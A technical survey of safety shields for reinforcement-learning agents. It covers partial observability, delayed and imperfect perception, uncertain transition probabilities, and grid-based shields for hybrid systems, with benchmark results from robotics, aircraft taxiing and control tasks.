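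In three of nine test models, the program could not compute a shield for the whole model within an hour, but it could compute one room by room. In the largest model, which had 1.2 million states, the planner without a shield entered unsafe states 1.9 times per run on average and earned a reward of 1,008. With the room-by-room shield checking every simulated step, the planner never entered an unsafe state, but its reward fell to 540 and its planning time rose from 0.87 to 1.4 seconds per step. In a Refuel model with 1,081 states, the same kind of shield raised the reward from −199 to 934.

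The planner represents its belief with a sample of possible states, which may omit an unlikely but dangerous state. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the shield could then allow an unsafe action. A shield that tracks the exact support does not have this weakness.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) applies the same idea to learning agents. The method divides the states into regions, such as the four quadrants of a grid. Each region's model also includes the states just outside its border, and treats them as states the agent never leaves. If a region does not contain the goal, the border states that lead towards the goal serve as substitute goals. The method can then compute all the regional shields in parallel. While the agent is running, each shield receives the part of the support that lies in its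 region, and the agent may take only actions that every shield allows.

| Environment | States in the full model | Time for one shield | Time for regional shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 10 by 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Evade, 8 by 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Evade, 10 by 10 | 16,391 | over 100,000 s | 1,609 s |
| Intercept, 16 by 16 | 49,235 | over 100,000 s | 4,601 s |

The largest model for which Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu could compute a single shield had 10,368 states, and the largest they list for the regional shields has about five times as many. They describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment, which is more than these counts show. They also shielded a 16-by-16 version of Evade, but do not give its total number of states.

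In their learning experiments, agents with regional shields had no violations. During training, they completed 75 per cent of their runs successfully, compared with 90 per cent with a single shield and 25 per cent without a shield. After training, agents with either kind of shield reached 95 per cent.

The theorem for regional shields guarantees that the agent never enters an unsafe state by an allowed action, but not that an allowed action always exists. Suppose the two corridors belong to different regions and the robot has no camera. The shield for A then allows only "forward" and the shield for B allows only "back", so the robot has no allowed action. A single shield would prevent this situation, but regional shields may not, because each covers only part of the support. Sheng and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the entire support to belong to one room's winning region.

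### Observations that arrive late

A shield can also be uncertain about the state because its information is out of date. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, consider a car whose sensor data arrive up to δ time steps late. From the exact state δ steps ago and the car's actions since then, the shield can compute every possible current state. If a pedestrian can walk one metre per step and the delay is two steps, the pedestrian may be up to two metres from the last observed position.

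The specification here is a safety property, and the shield treats the pedestrian as an opponent, as in an ordinary safety game. However, the allowed actions depend on the last observed state and the δ actions taken since then, and the number of these combinations grows exponentially with the delay. To limit the work, the program solves the game for a delay of one step, then two, and so on. If the agent cannot stay safe from a state under a short delay, it cannot under a longer one, so the program discards that state before moving to the next delay.

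Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in the driving simulator CARLA, using half-second time steps. In a scenario with a pedestrian crossing, computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. The shielded car braked earlier when the delay was longer, and it never broke the safety rule. Rounding errors in the model occasionally left the shield with no allowed action, so the lack of violations depends partly on the researchers' cautious model of the car's acceleration and braking.

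In a separate grid world, a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot's score over 2,000 steps fell from 42.5 to 26.8 treasures, and the number of interventions rose from 91 to 122. The robot had to keep a greater distance from the child's last known position.

### Goals that supports cannot express

Supports are enough for reach-avoid specifications, but not for every ω-regular objective. Suppose a robot must guess which of two corridors it is in, in each of infinitely many rounds, and wins if it guesses right infinitely often and wrong only finitely often. It can look as many times as it likes before guessing. Each look halves the probability of a wrong guess, but never reduces it to zero.

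The robot can win by looking once in the first round, twice in the second, and so on. The probabilities of a wrong guess are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Their sum is finite, so with probability 1 the robot makes only finitely many mistakes. But both corridors are still possible at every guess, so we would conclude from the supports alone that the robot cannot win.

In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) use a similar example to show that such an analysis can miss winning strategies. It can also wrongly declare an objective achievable. No algorithm can avoid these errors in general, because even for co-Büchi objectives it is undecidable whether any policy can succeed with probability 1.

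They also identify two conditions under which supports are sufficient. If the agent is certain to learn its exact state again and again, whatever it does, analyzing supports gives the right answer for all Büchi and co-Büchi objectives. A stronger condition suffices for parity objectives in general. Every transition must have some chance of producing an observation that identifies the new state, as when a robot's positioning system occasionally gets a perfect fix. The problem is then EXPTIME-complete, as it is for reach-avoid specifications.

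*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) uses supports to guarantee a minimum probability of success when success is not certain. Suppose the robot in the corridor has no camera and believes with probability 0.9 that it is in A. Since {A} is a winning support, going forward succeeds with a probability of at least 0.9. The planner looks for actions that maximize this kind of lower bound, for any goal in linear temporal logic. It cannot add the remaining 0.1, the probability of being in corridor B, to the bound because the robot would have to go back to win from there.

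## Shielding with estimated perception errors: interval POMDPs

A neural network that interprets camera images can mistake almost any state for almost any other, though such errors are rare. A support shield may then block nearly every action. A shield could instead use the probability of each error, but engineers can only estimate these probabilities from a limited number of test images.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) build a shield that allows for the uncertainty in such estimates. Their main example is TaxiNet, a benchmark in which an aircraft must follow the centre line of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading from each camera image. The model has 15 states, which combine five ranges of distance with three of heading, plus a failure state. The engineer knows the transition probabilities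 exactly but has to estimate Z(o | s), the probability that the network outputs o when the true state is s.

These error rates don't depend on the controller. A new controller may steer the aircraft into some states more often than the old one did, but this doesn't change how often the network misreads an image from a given state.

### From test images to intervals

If the network reads k of the n test images from state s as o, then k/n estimates Z(o | s), but this estimate can be far off when n is small. The shield therefore uses a Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower end is the rate at which k or more readings of o would have probability α/2, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would have probability α/2. The interval contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − α for every sample size, which some narrower intervals don't guarantee.

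For example, if the network never made a particular error in 100 images, the 95 per cent interval for that error runs from 0 to 3.6 per cent.

The shield's guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being wrong. TaxiNet has 16 × 16 = 256 error rates, so for a joint confidence of 95 per cent, each interval may be wrong with a probability of about 0.0002. This widens the intervals and raises the upper end in the example from 3.6 to 8.8 per cent.

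An interval POMDP is a POMDP with an interval in place of each observation probability. The intervals account for the uncertainty from using a limited number of test images, but not for every change after deployment. For example, if fog pushes the true error rates outside the intervals, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Tracking every belief the intervals allow

The method starts from an ordinary shield for an agent that sees the true state. In the version with a full guarantee, the designer chooses a set C of safe states, and the ordinary shield allows an action in state s if the next state is in C with probability at least γ. When the agent is uncertain about its state, the probability that an action is safe is the total belief in the states where the ordinary shield allows it.

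Different error rates within the intervals lead to different beliefs after the same history. Ideally, the new shield would compute all of these beliefs and allow an action only if it is safe with probability at least β under each.

This exact set of beliefs is too complicated to track. Bayes' rule now contains uncertain error rates, and dividing by the total can give the set a shape that linear constraints cannot describe. The number of extreme cases also grows exponentially with time, because each one can branch at every step depending on which end of each interval is worst.

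Scarbro and Mangal therefore use a larger set with a simpler description, which they call an envelope. It records only the lowest and highest possible probability of each state. The shield updates it with linear programs, optimisation problems whose goal and constraints are all linear and which standard software solves quickly. After each action and reading, the update works as follows:

1. Apply the known transition probabilities to the beliefs in the old envelope.
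2. Multiply the probability of each state by a rate from the interval for the new reading. Since a product of two unknowns is not linear, replace it with linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies.
3. Change the variables so that the division in Bayes' rule becomes a set of linear constraints. This step is exact.
4. For each state, solve one linear program for its lowest new probability and another for its highest.

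Another linear program finds the lowest probability, over the envelope, that an action is safe. Because the envelope contains every belief in the exact set, the shield may block an action that the exact shield would allow, but it never allows one that the exact shield would block. The calculation also lets the error rates vary within their intervals from step to step, which makes it even more cautious. On TaxiNet, the lowest safety probability in the envelope was on average about 0.05 below the lowest found by random sampling, so the approximation is conservative but not extremely loose.

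A small example shows one update. A system has two states and never leaves the one it is in. The current envelope gives state 1 a probability b between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then produces a reading whose probability is w₁, between 0.7 and 0.9, in state 1 and w₂, between 0.2 and 0.4, in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is

b′ = b w₁ / (b w₁ + (1 − b) w₂).

It is lowest when b and w₁ are as small as possible and w₂ is as large as possible:

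0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.538.

The opposite choices give 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.871, so the new envelope runs from 0.538 to 0.871. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield blocks it at β = 0.6 and allows it at β = 0.5. A shield that used the midpoints of all three ranges would estimate the probability of state 1 as about 0.73 and allow the action at β = 0.6. A support shield would block the action regardless of β, because state 2 is still possible.

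### A guarantee with two probabilities

The main theorem involves two kinds of chance. With probability at least λ, the test images produce intervals that contain all the true error rates. If they do, the system stays in the safe set for H steps with probability at least

(β × γ)ᴴ.

At each step, the chosen action is safe in the true state with probability at least β, and a safe action keeps the system in the set with probability at least γ. The theorem assumes that the shield can always allow at least one action.

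The bound falls quickly as runs get longer. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, it is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.28 after 25. With β = 0.9, it is 0.12 after 20 steps. To guarantee 95 per cent safety over 20 steps, a designer would have to set β to about 0.997, and the shield would block many more actions. In the TaxiNet tests with β = 0.95, 66 per cent of runs avoided failure, which is well above the bound of 36 per cent, but a failure rate of one in three is still far too high for an aircraft.

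### Failing and getting stuck on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on TaxiNet and three other tasks. Two are new versions of tasks from the support shield's experiments: Obstacle, with 50 states but only three different readings, and Refuel, with 344 states and 29 readings. They hid from the Refuel rover whether it had any fuel left, because a trained controller had solved the original task almost perfectly without a shield. The third task is CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. Its model has 82 states and 82 readings.

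A controller trained by reinforcement learning proposed each action, and if the shield blocked it, a random allowed action replaced it. A run ended in failure, got stuck when the shield blocked every action, or lasted the full 15 to 30 steps. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck, out of 200 runs with error rates chosen at random from the intervals. For shields with a threshold β, the table reports the setting that produced the fewest failures.

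| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | not feasible | not feasible |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Latest reading only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Support | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | not feasible |

The single-belief shield applies Bayes' rule to the estimated error rates as if they were exact. The sampling shield tracks 500 beliefs consistent with the intervals. It can miss the worst consistent beliefs, so it has no guarantee.

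In CartPole, a single reading almost identifies the state, and all the shields that could run did equally well. History matters more in TaxiNet and Obstacle. On both, the envelope shield failed less often than the single-belief shield but got stuck more often. This was also true when the researchers searched within the intervals for the error rates that caused the most failures. With those rates on TaxiNet, the envelope shield failed in 27 per cent of runs and got stuck in 34.5 per cent, while the single-belief shield failed in 37.5 per cent and got stuck in 14 per cent.

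The support shield of Carr, Junges and colleagues had no winning support on TaxiNet, meaning no set of possible positions from which a policy could guarantee safety. A noisy reading is consistent with several runway positions that need different steering corrections, and every set of possible positions the aircraft could reach contained such a conflict. The shield blocked almost every run from the first step.

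The envelope shield's advantage over the single-belief shield is less certain than the table suggests. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.95, the single-belief shield failed in 36 per cent of TaxiNet runs, got stuck in 1 per cent and completed the other 63 per cent. The envelope shield never completed more than 53 per cent. In a separate test with intervals of different widths, the lowest failure rates were 27 per cent for the envelope shield and 29.5 per cent for the single-belief shield, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The envelope shield got stuck in 19.5 per cent of those runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5 per cent.

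The envelope shield is also slow. A decision on TaxiNet took 83 milliseconds on average, compared with 9 microseconds for a single belief. Each update needs two linear programs per state, and each program has four to five variables per state. Every step therefore takes 164 programs with more than 300 variables each on CartPole, and 688 programs with about 1,400 to 1,700 variables each on Refuel. Scarbro and Mangal found the shield impractical on both. The support shield also failed on Refuel, because there were too many reachable supports to list in advance.

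### Conformal shielding

An earlier method, presented in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), does not track beliefs. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that makes the network output a set of states instead of a single estimate. Labelled images held out from training determine how large these sets must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 0.95. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

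This method needs no model of how images arise or how the network misreads them. However, the chosen probability applies only to images from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A shielded aircraft visits different positions from the aircraft that collected the images, so it may encounter difficult images more often. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues suggest, as future work, collecting new images with the shielded aircraft and repeating the calibration. They prove a limit on total risk only for agents with perfect perception that never get stuck.

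Scarbro and Mangal compared the two approaches on a version of TaxiNet that uses the network from the conformal experiments. That network processed images from a simulated robot.

| Shield and setting | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, confidence 0.995 | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, confidence 0.95 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Envelope, β = 0.9 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

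At high confidence, the prediction sets were so large that the conformal shield got stuck in most runs. At lower confidence it never got stuck, but three quarters of the runs failed. The conformal method uses less information because it ignores earlier images and treats every state in a prediction set alike. The comparison assumes the distribution of images stays the same, so it doesn't test the method's main theoretical weakness.

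### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

Several shields from 2026 address the opposite problem, in which the agent observes the true state but the engineer has to estimate the transition probabilities. The model is then an interval MDP, which gives each transition probability as an interval. A robust shield evaluates every action using the worst probabilities within the intervals. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield blocks it, while an optimistic shield, which uses the best probabilities, allows it.

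Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has to learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything out. If the record contains N examples of an action in a state, the interval for each outcome extends

√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

on either side of the estimate, where δ is the permitted probability that the interval is wrong. With δ = 0.001, this is about 0.19 for 100 examples and 0.02 for 10,000. The engineer must also know which transitions are possible and which states are unsafe. With high probability, every action the shield allows then respects the risk limit in the real environment, although the limit ignores past risk, as in other threshold shields.

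Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to two algorithms that try to improve on an existing policy. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded policies performed better on average than all the unshielded policies. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, agents with little data learned to avoid the holes but never reached the goal.

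*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the total probability of a violation. The shield gives the agent a risk budget, which the agent divides in advance among the possible next states. When the next state is random, the agent can therefore reserve the whole budget for the state where a risk is worth taking, which ProSh cannot do. Every policy the shield allows respects the limit for all probabilities within the intervals. If the shield's risk estimates are exact, the shield also permits the best policy with this property.

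The researchers sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed the required safety level with small or medium samples, while the robust shields met it in all the tests. However, agents with robust shields earned less reward when data were scarce. In one slippery Pacman maze, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no robust shield existed. Sampling more cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the engineer has to know in advance which transitions are impossible or assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists.

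Collecting the data can be dangerous if there is no simulator. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the probabilities while the agent learns, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. A robust shield can then block actions that the agent has rarely tried, so that the agent never collects the data that would show them to be safe. To avoid this, the agent takes a random action in 5 per cent of steps, even if the shield would block it, so safety during training is not guaranteed.

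In a task where an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the policy learned without a shield crashed in 99 per cent of episodes. With the adaptive shield, the crash rate was about 4 per cent, roughly the same as with a shield computed from the true probabilities, but the reward was 8.3 compared with 19.9. For these results, the adaptive shield used an estimator that adapts quickly but whose intervals have no statistical guarantee. With guaranteed intervals, the agent never crashed but ended with a negative reward.

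Robust shields did not always produce safer policies. In an aircraft task, the agent gathered most of its data on the first acceptable route it found. Other routes looked more dangerous because their intervals were wider, so the shield kept the agent on the first route even when a safer one might have existed.

All three methods require the agent to see the true state, and the envelope shield also requires exact transition probabilities. An engineer who has to estimate both the state and the probabilities cannot rely on either guarantee.

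### Does getting stuck count as safety?

In the benchmarks, a run ends as soon as the shield blocks every action. The run does not count as a failure because the system is still in the safe set, but the simulation does not show what would happen next. In Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues' taxiing model, the aircraft moves forward whether it steers left, right or straight ahead. If the shield blocks all three and the aircraft has no other way to respond, it keeps moving with no safe action left. The researchers list possible responses, such as halting, taking another reading or alerting a human operator, but do not model them.

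Getting stuck also lowers the failure rate, because a run that ends at step 3 cannot fail at step 10. The conformal shield with a confidence of 0.995 failed in 12.5 per cent of all runs, but in 86 per cent of the runs that did not get stuck. On the main TaxiNet benchmark, the failure rates over all runs were 25.5 per cent for the envelope shield and 36 per cent for the single belief with β = 0.9. Among the runs that did not get stuck, the rates were 32 and 36 per cent, a much smaller difference.

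Which shield is better therefore depends on how bad getting stuck is compared with failing. Compared with the single belief at β = 0.9, the envelope shield prevented about 10 failures per 100 TaxiNet runs and caused about 20 more stuck runs. This is worthwhile only if getting stuck is less than about half as bad as failing. If it is less than about a quarter as bad, the shield that uses only the latest reading is better still, although it completed no runs. In Refuel, the same shield with a low threshold completed 97 per cent of runs and failed in 3 per cent. The single-belief shield avoided these failures but got stuck in 84 per cent of runs, so it is preferable only if a failure is at least 28 times as bad as getting stuck.

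A shield with a high stuck rate counts as safe only if the system can stop safely. A rover on flat ground may be able to stop without harm, leaving only its task unfinished. The designer can then include stopping as an action in the model, so that the shield always has an action to allow. An aircraft that is landing may have no such action, and a stuck shield is then at best an early warning for the pilot.

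Like TempestPy, the shields of Galesloot and colleagues and of Brorholt and colleagues avoid getting stuck by allowing the least risky actions when no action meets the limit. In Brorholt and colleagues' aircraft task, the shield relied on this exception most of the time.

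## Dividing a continuous state space into cells: shields for hybrid systems

A drone's position and speed are real numbers, so it has infinitely many possible states, and a program cannot mark them one at a time. Many real systems are also hybrid, meaning they combine gradual change with sudden changes, such as a thermostat switching on a heater or a ball hitting the ground.

The usual model of such a system is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes. In each mode, the variables change smoothly according to a fixed law. The automaton can jump to another mode and may reset some variables when it does. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second when its valve is in one position and rises by 1 to 3 centimetres per second when it is in the other.

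### Why exact reachability is out of reach

To build a shield, a designer has to know which states each action can lead to. For most hybrid systems this question is undecidable.

Henzinger and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide reachability for automata whose variables change at rates within fixed intervals, as in the water tank, but only under two conditions. The automaton must never compare two variables that have different rates, and it must reset a variable whenever that variable's rate changes. If either condition is dropped, the problem is undecidable. For example, adding a single stopwatch, which can pause and resume, to an automaton with ordinary clocks lets it simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer that can run any program. An algorithm for reachability would then also determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

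A shield only has to look ahead by one control period, the time until the agent's next action, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that reachability within a time limit is decidable for automata of this kind if no variable ever decreases, but undecidable in general if variables can both rise and fall. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) proves that even approximating the probability of reaching a state is undecidable for simple hybrid systems with random delays.

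In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) prove that a program can find a proof of any true claim that a system can reach some state, if the claim is robust, meaning that it stays true when the numbers in it change very slightly. But a shield needs proofs that an action cannot reach an unsafe state, and the theorem doesn't cover such claims in general.

### From a grid to a safety game

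*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) replaces an infinite state space with a finite grid of cells. In its main example, an agent has to keep a ball bouncing. The ball drops from 7 to 10 metres and keeps a random 85 to 97 per cent of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent decides whether to hit the ball downwards. Each hit carries a penalty of 1 and works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The agent fails if the ball is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at 1 metre per second or less.

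The state consists of the ball's height and velocity. The construction works as follows:

1. Divide the range of heights and velocities into rectangular cells of equal size.
2. Mark every cell that contains an unsafe state.
3. For each cell and action, list every cell the ball could be in one period later, from any starting point in the cell and with any random outcome.
4. Solve the safety game in which the agent picks an action and the environment picks one of the listed cells.
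5. While the system runs, find the cell that contains the current state and allow the actions that are safe for that cell.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield safe for the cells is also safe for the original system. The ball always lands in one of the listed cells, and the shield allows an action only if all of those cells are safe.

The reverse does not hold. The marking can spread to cells from which the real ball would be safe, because the game lets the environment choose a new starting point within the current cell at every step, as if the ball had jumped there. Smaller cells reduce this effect, but more of them are needed to cover the state space.

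### Sampling and the gap in the proof

Step 3 is the reachability problem again. For the ball, an algorithm can solve it by deciding a formula about real numbers, though this may take doubly exponential time. If the equations of motion include functions such as sine, the problem becomes undecidable.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore estimate the list by simulation. Their program places n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulates one period from each point and records the cells where the simulations end. It samples a random quantity as an extra dimension or, where possible, uses the quantity's worst value, such as the bounce that loses the most speed.

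This method can miss a cell that the ball reaches only from a point between the samples. The environment then has fewer moves in the game than in reality. The safety theorem assumes a complete list of successors, so it does not cover the shields the researchers built.

They tested these shields instead. In 100 million random steps with the ball, three points per dimension were enough for the list to include, more than 99 per cent of the time, the cell the ball reached, for cells up to 1 unit wide. They then ran a million episodes in which an agent proposed random actions and the shield corrected them. With cells 0.02 units wide and two points per dimension, they found a run in which the ball stopped bouncing, but they found none with four or more points.

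A million runs without a failure show, with 99 per cent confidence, that an agent acting at random has a probability of failure below about five in a million per run. The researchers chose a random agent because a trained one may already avoid danger and so test the shield less. But a trained agent might also visit the gaps in the list more often, for example if states near the danger carry low penalties, so the figure doesn't apply to every agent.

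Results for a voltage converter show how sampling can hide a problem with the grid. On the coarsest grid, with two sampled points per dimension, the program produced a shield that passed all the tests. With three or four points, it found more transitions and no safe strategy from the starting state. The first shield existed only because the program had missed these transitions. They may have been harmless artefacts of the large cells, since the tests found no failures and finer grids produced shields.

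The rigorous alternative is to calculate a set that is certain to include every real successor. The researchers did this for the ball with the program JuliaReach, using cells 0.01 units wide.

| Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, four points per dimension | 19 minutes | No failures in tests |
| JuliaReach, time step of 0.002 | 24.5 hours | No shield for the starting state |
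| JuliaReach, time step of 0.001 | 41 hours | Shield with a proof of safety |

The two shields were almost the same, with JuliaReach's slightly more cautious. The proof with JuliaReach took 41 hours, about 130 times as long as the other method. A designer has to do this only once, so the time could be acceptable for a dangerous machine. However, the ball follows linear equations between bounces, which makes it an easy case for JuliaReach, and most real systems would take longer.

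*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) instead uses data to learn bounds on where the system can go. It uses these bounds to derive a set of cells the system can certainly reach and a larger set it might reach. A shield built from the larger set would keep the guarantee as long as the learned bounds are correct.

### How quickly the grid grows

A grid with 100 divisions per dimension has 10,000 cells in two dimensions, a million in three and 100 million in four. The number of simulations per cell also grows with the number of dimensions. With four sample points per dimension, each four-dimensional cell needs 256 simulations per action, so the whole grid needs 25.6 billion. Putting several agents on one grid makes this worse, because each agent adds its own dimensions.

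Brorholt and colleagues needed over five hours to compute a shield for an oil pump, using 1.1 million cells and four points per dimension. A coarser grid takes less computation but may yield no shield. For a car that follows another car, the program found no shield with 190,000 cells but found one within 36 minutes with 1.5 million.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) calls this growth the usual state explosion of grid-based methods. Its method works only for systems with few continuous dimensions and a finite set of actions, so it can't handle a steering angle that varies continuously.

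### Choosing better coordinates

Rectangular cells work poorly for systems that move along curves. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles a round obstacle at a constant distance from its centre, so it never hits the obstacle. But on a grid of 16 squares, the backward marking spreads outwards from the obstacle until every square is marked unsafe.

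The problem disappears if the grid uses polar coordinates, which describe a position by its angle and its distance from the centre. Since the distance never changes, no cell outside the obstacle leads to a cell inside it, and the marking stops immediately.

To find the successors of a cell in the new coordinates, the program converts the cell's points to the original coordinates, simulates one period and converts the results back. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is also correct for the original system, provided that the list of successors is complete. If several original states have the same new coordinates, the program has to include all of them, which can make the shield more cautious but not unsafe.

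For the bouncing ball, a useful coordinate is mechanical energy. With height p, velocity v and a mass of 1 kilogram, it is

E = 9.81p + v²/2.

The ball's energy changes only when it bounces or the agent hits it. A grid of energy and velocity works well because these two values also determine the height. A grid of energy and height fails because a rising ball and a falling one can share a cell, and the program then marks every cell as unsafe.

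| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | Angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Angle and adjusted angular velocity | 900 | 400 |

For the satellite, the computing time fell from 161 seconds to 10. The ball's new shield took 1.3 seconds. The researchers compare this with the earlier 19 minutes, but that was for a grid of 3.6 million cells, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of the new coordinates. The researchers chose the grid sizes by eye so that the old and new shields looked similar, and neither shield in a pair is strictly more permissive than the other.

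For the pole, the researchers knew of no useful quantity that stays constant. They ran the backward marking for only three steps on a coarse grid to get a rough outline of the safe region. They then fitted a cubic curve through its middle and measured angular velocity relative to the curve. This requires no physical insight, but it reduced the number of cells by only about half, and the researchers have not yet turned it into a general method.

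In all three systems, agents that learned in the original coordinates did best with the new shield. The satellite agent, which earned rewards for visiting destinations, had an average return of 1.50 with the new shield, 1.12 without a shield and 0.79 with the old one. The old shield blocked a large safe area around the central obstacle, which probably explains the low return.

These shields guarantee safety only at the moments when the agent acts. Between two such moments, the satellite could clip the edge of an obstacle without entering an unsafe state in the model. A designer could prevent this by enlarging the obstacles in the model.

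### Automating and compressing the shield

In the first experiments, the researchers had to write the sampling code for each model by hand. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that automates the construction. It is part of Uppaal, a tool for modelling and checking real-time systems. The user supplies a model, a safety rule and the dimensions of the grid.

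Uppaal Coshy cannot easily detect where randomness enters a model, so it simulates each sample point several times to capture different outcomes. This works for any probability distribution but can miss rare outcomes. The user can leave variables out of the grid to reduce the number of cells, and the program then fixes them at their initial values. This is harmless if a variable only counts costs, but it can make the shield unsafe if the variable affects safety.

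The user must also decide whether leaving the grid counts as safe. If it does, the ball's shield is more permissive. Otherwise, the shield forbids hitting the ball when it is already moving very fast.

A shield can take up a lot of memory because it stores the allowed actions for every cell. The CAAP algorithm merges neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions into larger rectangles and stores the result as a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is the velocity below 3?". It enlarges one rectangle at a time until the next cells allow different actions or already belong to another finished rectangle. The compressed shield allows exactly the same actions as the original.

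| System | Cells | Regions after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 |

Half of the ball's cells represent a ball that has already stopped, so they are easy to merge. None of the four shields failed in 10,000 test runs, which puts the probability of failure per run below about 0.05 per cent.

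Compression helps a shield fit on a small embedded computer but doesn't make it faster to compute, because the program must first fill in the whole grid. Better coordinates reduce both computing time and size. In the 2024 experiments, the ball's 650-cell shield became a decision tree with 49 nodes.

### Training with the shield or adding it later

The 2023 experiments covered five systems: the ball, the converter, the oil pump, the following car and a random walk. In the random walk, the agent must cross a line before time runs out, using slow steps that carry a small penalty or fast steps that carry a large one. The converter must raise 10 volts to 15, with an error of at most half a volt and as little switching as possible. The pump must keep the amount of oil in a tank low but within limits.

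Brorholt and colleagues compared agents that had a pre-shield throughout training to agents that trained without a shield and received a post-shield afterwards. The comparison therefore measures the effect of training with a shield together with the difference between the two kinds of shield. A third group never had a shield but received penalties of 0 to 1,000 for violations during training. With low penalties, these agents had the lowest costs but broke the safety rules. Higher penalties made them safer but did not guarantee safety.

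The agents that trained with a shield did better than those that received one later. The table shows the results for the following car, where a lower cost means it followed more closely. When the post-shield intervened, it often had several safe actions to choose from, so the researchers tried different ways of choosing.

| Shield | Average cost | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-shield during training | 6,912 | – |
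| Post-shield, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Post-shield, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Post-shield, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Post-shield, agent's preferred safe action | 11,493 | 14.6 |

Even with the best post-shield, the cost was more than 50 per cent higher than with the pre-shield. An agent that trains without a shield may learn a strategy that depends on unsafe states, and the rest of that strategy may work badly once the shield blocks those states.

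Shielding also worked better than penalties on the bouncing ball. In the 2023 experiments, an agent trained with a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball stop used about 48 hits in two minutes and was still not safe. In the Uppaal Coshy experiments, an agent trained only to minimize hits learned never to hit the ball, so the ball stopped in all 10,000 test runs. An agent trained with the shield used about 35 hits, and the ball never stopped in 10,000 runs.

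### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but not if it is driving fast. The grids above handle this by making velocity one of their dimensions. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, instead start from a finite set of positions and calculate rates of change from the most recent ones. With time steps of length Δ and positions s₁, s₂, …, the speed and acceleration at step t are

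speed = (sₜ − sₜ₋₁) / Δ

acceleration = (sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂) / Δ².

A limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, involves four consecutive positions. In general, a limit of order k involves k + 1, where speed has order 1, acceleration order 2 and jerk order 3.

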